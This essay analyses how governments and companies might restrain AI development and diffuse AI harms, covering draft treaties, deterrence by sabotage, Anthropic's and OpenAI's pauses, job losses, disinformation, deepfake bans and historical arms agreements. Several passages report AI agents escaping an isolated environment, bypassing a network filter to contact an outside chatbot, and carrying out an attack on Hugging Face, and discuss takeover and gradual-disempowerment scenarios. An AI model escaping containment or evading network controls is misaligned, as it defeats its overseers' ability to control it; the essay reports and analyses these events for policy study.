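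Company controls therefore restrain some important developers and benefit people in other countries, but they don't yet include commitments between American and Chinese companies. The hardest promise to obtain would probably be to keep the parameters of the most dangerous models private. Anthropic already does this and would give up nothing, while Chinese developers would lose one of their main advantages over American competitors, because their free models win them users around the world.

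## Limits on frontier development: a severe risk that is not narrow

If developers lost control of an AI system far more capable than people, the loss could be permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but in 2023 hundreds of prominent figures also signed a statement comparing the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

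No government should want a rival to lose control of an AI system, since an escaped system would not stop at a border. That shared fear should make restraint easier, but limits on frontier development would restrict something governments value. Companies earn billions of dollars from better models, and governments expect growth and military strength from them, whereas nobody needs a machine that can launch missiles by itself. Governments also can't just forbid a single act, because a developer can't tell beforehand which of its many engineering decisions will produce a system it can't control.

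Restraint by most developers may not be enough, because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone. The course provider AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a developer may misjudge the danger, and that even one that understands it may rush because it expects a rival to build the technology first and trusts itself more than that rival.

### A binding halt with inspectors

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press all other states to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

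The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. This ceiling is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could go on using existing models.

The coalition would also locate existing chips, track new ones and ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

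Better training methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could produce in under two months what used to take four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

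The draft therefore also bans research that would make general models more capable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and require monitored training runs to use approved methods. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large building that a satellite can photograph.

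The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, exposing some secrets, creating powers that governments could abuse and ending the American lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The main objection is that the two governments that expect to gain the most from AI would have to give up the most, because of a danger nobody can measure. A government that already fears human extinction might accept that, but one that thinks the risk is small would see only the losses.

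The draft also compromises by letting countries keep their chips, so one that left the treaty could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues think that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but this would also end existing AI services.

Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Once a model can do much of AI research by itself, inspectors must control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but under the draft, governments would stop development well before AI could do the rest.

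### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a restraint that needs no treaty. States don't try to dominate others through AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

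The threat of sabotage works only if states can see what their rivals are building, damage it, and tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. In the earlier payoff example, before accounting for accident risk, a state got 5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave the racer with 0, a 40 per cent chance of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as from mutual restraint.

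But the rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose it gets 0 if it lets the racer win and 1 if it sabotages the project, but sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that lowers its payoff by 30. Sabotage is then worth −2 on average, so the threat is a bluff. The rival would sabotage the project only if it expected to get less than −2 if the racer won. The threat is therefore most believable between governments that think the winner will dominate everyone else, and that belief also makes racing more attractive.

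The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive attack especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate others, but they still think carefully designed deterrence could help discourage racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that covert attacks are also dangerous because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

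Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents. It discourages deliberate bids for dominance, but a company can lose control of a system that no foreign government considered a threat, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Pacing instead of stopping

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down without stopping. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter from July. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. One is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

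Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their models safer.

Under Amodei's plan, each company would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on development speed. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Governments would also negotiate with China, starting with pre-release tests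 of powerful models and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a US law instead. The law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

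An international limit on the speed of AI development would require a way to measure that speed. Amodei offers the US-Soviet SALT agreements as a model, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count the missiles those agreements limited but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model. Evaluators inside the companies could tell, which is a good reason to start with them. But an agreement with China would also require evaluators in Chinese laboratories, and each government would have to trust them.

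The length of the wait also matters. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a scenario in which six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would add at most 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the longer waits could use up the whole American lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

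Amodei wants to widen the lead first, through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. He argues that a bigger lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. The New Indian Express doubts this, citing a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case the preprint models, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls could make the laggard less afraid by convincing it that the leader's warnings are only a tactic.

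### What Beijing and Washington answered

Beijing's response suggests that it saw the proposal as a tactic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times as calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He also says Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", but no official Chinese text with that phrase has been found. Xi has repeatedly said that AI should remain under human control, so China may object less to limits themselves than to a slowdown that comes with measures to keep it behind.

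Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Taken literally, this means no reduction in accident risk would be worth losing the race. Trump later promised "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not mention any limit on development.

The two positions reinforce each other. Bessent's remark gives Chinese officials reason to think the United States would use any pause to pull further ahead, and the Chinese reaction makes it easier for Americans to argue that China will not stop.

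Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer is that rules can hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only large firms can afford to follow would let those firms shut others out. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He agrees that competition is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. These are good reasons to distrust a plan that companies control, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

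### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some companies slowed down without waiting for governments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

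OpenAI paused work again in September, this time on the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company gave no end date but said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

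Anthropic also paused some work after accidents. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt of several weeks to its riskier training environments, and it also stopped outside cyber evaluations. In November it announced a delay that it said no incident had caused. Its next model had been due to begin pretraining in November, but the company put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models and adopted the 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

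OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop after an accident even if its rivals promise nothing. An accident can raise the company's estimate of the danger, and another one could bring lawsuits or regulation. But these motives last only until the company believes it has fixed the problem. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed, because chips that were not training models could have served customers instead. It was so short of computing power in September that it had closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

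Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can give up an advantage without first suffering a disaster of its own. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of an earlier lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

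Still, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, so an accident did influence him, though it happened at another company. Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting the model against theft, which it would want to do anyway. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, but smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

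Outsiders also can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches is highly critical of the company but accepts that something was probably postponed, since Anthropic had told investors about the delay in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Rivals have copied the promises more readily than the delays. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan within two days, and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are not giving evaluators full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. No competitor is known to have matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, though these releases don't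 show whether it slowed the training of later models.

OpenAI complained in a November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This is the problem of an assurance game, but among companies rather than governments. In September, Altman had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with rival laboratories. Without such a pause, a cautious company can't tell whether its restraint makes the field safer or only helps a competitor.

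### Dividing the danger into smaller rules

Rivals that reject a general slowdown might still accept limits on particular parts of the work.

| Rule | Why rivals might accept it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests before release | Each learns how its own models can fail | Models a company uses only internally |
| Protection of model parameters against theft | Each protects its own investment | Loss of control by the owner; open-weight models |
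| Human approval of chosen research steps | It costs little while AI still needs human help | Steps not on the list; approval without understanding |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | The delay is short if everyone waits | Anything that emerges after the wait |

Protecting a model against theft requires the least trust, because each company benefits from securing its own model even if its rivals do nothing. For the same reason, an agreement on security would add little to what companies already want to do.

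Shared tests would help more if they covered models before companies used them internally. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did their damage before any release, and a model that helps build its successor may never reach the public. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use. But a rival is more likely to share a test method than to let a foreign inspector use it on an unreleased model.

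Human approval is appealing because it resembles the pledge on nuclear weapons, but there are far more decisions to approve. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes a day to a company's training software and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time workers. With 100,000 changes a day, it would take more than 1,000 workers. A workable rule would have to require approval for only a few decisions, such as starting a large training run, changing what the training rewards, or letting a new model work on its successor.

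Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor with no human involvement, so governments would give up almost nothing by banning this today and could agree to a ban fairly easily. They would give something up only once AI could do the work, when a company that removed the last human approvals might move much faster than its rivals. Adopting the ban now would still give officials time to work out how to check compliance.

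The 14-day wait has a different kind of loophole. Anthropic exempts work on safety and security, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides what counts. Research that makes a model easier to supervise can also make it more useful, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell which work should be exempt. A rule that covered all research would be clearer but would delay the safety work that the wait is meant to allow.

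Even if everyone followed all these rules, a model could become too capable to control while passing its tests, staying on protected computers and getting human approval at every listed step. OpenAI argues that this could happen even with a system that shares human values perfectly, if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve.

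OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight scores 8. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

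## Why diffuse harms resist international control, and where they do not

Only a few companies train frontier models, so governments at least know whom to regulate. Job losses and disinformation, by contrast, come from millions of people and firms, most of whom use AI in ordinary ways. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility for such harms is spread across so many people and systems that the usual ways of holding someone accountable stop working.

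### How a harm escapes agreement

Diffuse harms do not meet the condition that only a few actors can cross the line. Suppose 50 countries allow some use of AI that benefits each of them by 1, and each country's use does 0.05 units of harm to every country, including itself. If all of them allow it, each has a net loss of 1.5 (50 × 0.05 − 1), so all would be better off if none did. But a country that gives it up alone loses 1 and avoids only 0.05 units of harm. If just two countries caused the same total harm, each would do 1.25 units to both. A country that stopped would lose 1 but avoid 1.25, so stopping would be worthwhile even if the other country continued.

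Small harms are also hard to measure. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues point out in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that a political post promoted by an algorithm does no acute harm to any one reader. The damage appears only across a whole society. This leaves governments without a clear limit or a visible breach when someone goes too far.

Slow onset makes breaches even harder to see and reduces the loss that governments fear. A government that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's would treat a loss of 20 in 20 years as a loss of about 2.4 today. That is close to the low-loss version of the earlier payoff example, in which racing is always the better choice. LaForge and colleagues add that law changes more slowly than AI, so a risk may become a priority only once society relies too heavily on the technology to change course.

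Often the harm and the benefit come from the same use. Software that lets one accountant do the work of three makes accounting cheaper and removes two jobs. A government can't forbid the job losses and keep the savings, so the condition that controls give up little benefit isn't met.

Much of the damage also stays within one country. When an American loses a job to AI, the loss falls mostly on the United States and hardly affects China. Even when a harm crosses borders, governments may not agree that it is a harm. A government that wants to suppress criticism will define dangerous speech differently from one that wants to protect it. A ban would also require any government that uses the banned method to give up something it values.

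### Job losses and the missing trigger

An international rule on job losses would need a trigger, a measurable event that obliges governments to act. The dispute over young American workers shows how hard it would be to define that trigger.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and tracked employment using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

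Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. A rule about young workers might therefore have applied when one triggered by falling total employment would not have.

The cause is also disputed. Google economists attributed the original finding to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

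Other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, so something else may have caused at least some of the earliest decline. A review for Brookings describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage.

Even the same researchers can produce different figures for the same period. In data up to July 2025, their earlier method, which adjusts for shocks to individual firms, gave a relative decline of 13 per cent, while the simpler comparison they now prefer gives 15 per cent. A treaty that required governments to act at a decline of 14 per cent would have applied under the second method but not the first. The difference matters little in research, but a government that wanted to avoid the obligation could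 defensibly cite the lower figure.

Even if governments agreed on a trigger, they would still have to decide what to restrain. A country that slowed automation could lose business to one that didn't. Similarly, Dasdan argues that a firm that uses higher productivity to shorten hours is at a disadvantage against one that uses it to increase output, so workers receive less of the gain than they could. But figures he cites show annual working hours in industrial countries falling from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, though the decline largely stalled after the 1970s. Labour laws and unions helped bring hours down without a treaty between rivals, so competition makes protecting workers harder but not impossible.

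### Disinformation that governments practise

Governments can't agree to limit disinformation until they agree on what it is. The US constitution protects most false political speech, while Chinese authorities can punish people for spreading what officials regard as rumours. A treaty based on American law would forbid very little, and one based on Chinese practice could help governments suppress true reports.

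Some governments also spread disinformation themselves. A 2024 Reuters investigation found that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic. In 2023 Meta removed thousands of accounts that it linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The two governments' situation is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game, because each would like the other to stop but would have to give up its own campaigns in return. Each could also break an agreement and deny it, since the campaigns use fake identities.

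Rules about where content comes from avoid disputes over whether it is true. Since 2 December 2026, providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August have had to add machine-readable marks to their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). They risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. China also requires labels on AI-generated content. Neither the EU nor China adopted its rules in exchange for the other's, so a common policy on labels may be possible even if they don't trust each other much.

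But labels would help honest users more than they would hinder liars, because someone who wants to deceive people can run an open-weight model that adds no label, or write the false story without AI.

### The gradual loss of human influence

A diffuse AI risk can be as severe as any other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power.

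Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. Payment for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did this work better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

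Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people come to depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

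Scenarios in which people lose influence as AI advances rest on an argument about incentives, not on measurements of a loss already under way. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while this happens. If the decline of human institutions also disrupted the investment, electricity or chip factories that AI depends on, progress might stall before the loss of influence became permanent.

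But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, everyone would eventually share the loss from disempowerment, as they would after a mistaken nuclear launch. Governments would still find it much harder to agree on a limit. Each step towards disempowerment brings a benefit, such as a cheaper service or a faster decision. Any company or public office can take such a step, and no particular step is obviously the one that goes too far.

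Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have few outside reference points for measuring how well institutions serve people. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Two governments could easily count those decisions differently. If a manager approves every AI recommendation without reading it, one government might count the decisions as human and the other might count them as AI's.

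A country that acted alone could also end up weaker. If some countries gave up economic gains to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI's influence will mostly buy time, and that the success of these limits depends on international coordination.

Governments may not even want to prevent the loss. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems working as officials, if successfully controlled, wouldn't take bribes, build rival factions or challenge authority out of conviction. Rulers who care mainly about their own power might welcome that, at least until they lost control too. So the people who would have to negotiate a limit might gain first, even though everyone would eventually lose.

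### Rules that governments make for themselves

Some international rules do address diffuse harms. The EU's AI Act regulates uses such as software that screens job applicants, and the Council of Europe convention covers discrimination and opaque decisions, though ratification has barely begun.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies would withdraw existing products. A domestic rule on a diffuse harm therefore made companies give up products, which is more than most international statements on AI have achieved.

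Domestic rules are possible partly because much of the harm occurs within the country that makes them. A government that protects its own citizens gets most of the benefit whatever its rivals do, and it already has courts and inspectors to enforce the rules.

Competition can still weaken such rules. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The official reason was to have the necessary technical standards ready, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. But Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the law through Parliament, also promised entrepreneurs "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies could stay in Europe.

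A large market can extend its rules to companies abroad. The AI Act covers providers that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever those providers are based (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Whether such a provider also applies the rules to customers elsewhere depends on what it would lose by doing so.

Market influence spreads mild rules more easily than demanding ones. Suppose a company earns 100 in the EU and 400 elsewhere, and would spend 15 to maintain a separate EU version of its product. If an EU rule reduces earnings by 3 per cent wherever the company applies it, keeping a separate version costs 18 in total and complying worldwide costs 15, so the company follows the rule everywhere. If the rule reduces earnings by 5 per cent, a separate version costs 20 and worldwide compliance costs 25, so the company follows the rule only in the EU and people elsewhere don't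 get the protection.

None of these arrangements involves reciprocal restraint between rivals. China did not regulate human-like chatbots in return for an American limit, and a company that follows European rules to keep its European customers has made no promise to anyone else. There is no known case of the United States and China each giving up a use of AI that causes diffuse harm because the other did too. The claim that diffuse harms resist international control is therefore much stronger for bargains between rivals than for all rules with effects abroad.

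### Cutting a narrow act out of a diffuse harm

Governments can sometimes ban a definable act that contributes to a wider harm. Synthetic media may erode trust in many small ways, but a law can prohibit faking a nude image of a real person without consent. An EU ban on AI systems that do this, or that generate child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to regulators or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

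The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. National governments added a version to their negotiating position in March, while Parliament drafted its own, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. X's chatbot Grok had caused international outrage by briefly producing sexualised images of real people, including the Swedish deputy prime minister, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports. The regulation that delayed the AI Act's broad duties on high-risk systems also created a new ban on a narrow act, less than eight months after the Commission's proposal.

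The act is fairly easy to define. The image has to realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. Editing an existing picture does not count if the result exposes no more than the original. Most companies also give up little, because an image generator remains useful even if it can't undress people. They can keep selling a general system if it has adequate safeguards against such images.

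A clear ban doesn't guarantee enforcement. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide, so even perfect enforcement in the EU would directly affect only about a sixth of their traffic. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators the AI Act requires. The first day is too early to judge the law, but these gaps suggest that much work remains.

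Even proving a violation is hard. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, and none rejected it because of its content. Six produced a nude image for free. But the person in the photograph didn't exist, so the test doesn't prove that any site broke the law. A tester who used a real person's photograph without consent would do the harm the law is meant to prevent. Mantzarlis suggests legally protecting tests that use photographs donated for the purpose.

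Regulators can more easily target the companies these sites depend on. The sites use services from mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their stores, search results and platforms. Pressure on these companies won't stop somebody who runs an image model on a home computer. At least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

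Rivals can also cooperate against the worst of this material, because few governments would defend it. China, Russia and the EU have all signed the UN convention against cybercrime, which requires parties to criminalise child sexual abuse material online. The convention helps police pursue criminals and doesn't require any government to give up a tool it wants.

### What made the ozone layer different

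The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a treaty can control a diffuse harm as a whole. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The gases drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Vast numbers of people contributed to the damage, though any single spray can added a negligible amount.

The Montreal Protocol limited countries' production and imports of listed chemicals instead of regulating the people who used them. Relatively few companies made CFCs, so governments could check factories and trade records instead of homes. The companies developed substitutes, so people didn't have to give up refrigerators. The parties also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

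Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Air samples helped expose violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

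| Condition | CFC production | Job losses from AI | Disinformation | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Yes; radiation reaches every country | Mostly domestic | Partly; both sides are targets | Eventually, but rulers may gain first |
| Low forgone benefit | Yes, once substitutes existed | No | No, for states that practise it | No |
| Clear line | Yes; a list of chemicals | No agreed measure | No shared definition | No |
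| Few actors | Yes, among producers | No | No | No |
| Visible breach | Yes; air samples reveal emissions | Seldom; the cause is disputed | Seldom; operators hide | No |

The Montreal Protocol shows that a binding treaty can control a diffuse harm, but it isn't evidence that informal controls can. To repeat its success with AI, governments would need to find something that the harm depends on, that few companies make and that users can replace without losing much.

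Advanced chips meet the first two requirements fairly well, since TSMC makes almost all of them. But the same chip can run a medical model or a disinformation campaign, and no substitute chip runs only the medical model. Limiting the production of refrigerant gas gradually limited the damage, because every new refrigerator needed more of it. But once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people can copy it any number of times without going back to the developer.

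For jobs, the closest equivalent might be the distinction Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw between using AI to replace workers on a task and using it to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where replacement was more common, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helped. If governments could discourage only replacement, they would have something like a harmful chemical with a safe substitute. But the same model does both, depending on what people ask it to do. An employer could also use AI to help its experienced staff and then hire fewer beginners.

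Sexual deepfakes are closer to the ozone case, because an image generator that refuses to make them is a good substitute for one that makes them. But a limit on new models would not affect the copies of existing models that people already have.

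## Why agreements break after they are made

The Montreal Protocol has lasted since 1987, but governments have abandoned other agreements that worked for years. Sometimes one side's position changes and the agreement no longer suits it, or a new government comes to power that never wanted the agreement. Governments may also discover that they understood the terms differently, or leave an agreement over an unrelated dispute. Companies that agree to restrain themselves also have to worry about competitors that made no such commitment.

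### A change in relative position

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan could keep 315,000. The expensive naval race had continued for more than three years after the First World War. Leicht argues that the race stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

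Japan had asked for 70 per cent but settled for 60, partly because the United States, with its much larger economy, could have outbuilt it by a wider margin without a treaty. Britain and the United States also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way, because code-breakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation.

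By the early 1930s Japan's aims had changed. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who rejected the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty gained influence over those who thought Japan would lose an arms race with the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then its navy was already designing the battleship *Yamato*, almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The notice period at least gave other navies time to prepare, whereas a government can drop an informal control without warning.

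A limit on AI computing power that preserved today's American lead could fail in the same way. China might accept the limit while it can't get enough advanced chips, then abandon it once Chinese factories can make them. Negotiators could let China's share rise over time, but the United States would then have to agree in advance to a smaller lead.

### A change of government

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted tight limits on its uranium enrichment and regular visits from international inspectors, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting the main limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later.

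Donald Trump didn't want the Iran nuclear deal and withdrew from it, even though good inspections could show that Iran was complying. He could leave without asking the Senate because Barack Obama had treated the deal as a political commitment and never asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Leicht considers the deal far more effective than many other efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but still takes its end as a warning.

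Senate approval might have helped less than it seems. Trump also left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it, even though the Senate had approved the treaty 93 to 5. A formal agreement is much harder to conclude, but a determined president can still leave it.

The US-China dialogue on AI lapsed more quietly after the 2024 election. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration's approach was "far more laissez-faire". Neither government is known to have renounced the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, made the same month as the election, which can stay in effect without further meetings, unlike a dialogue.

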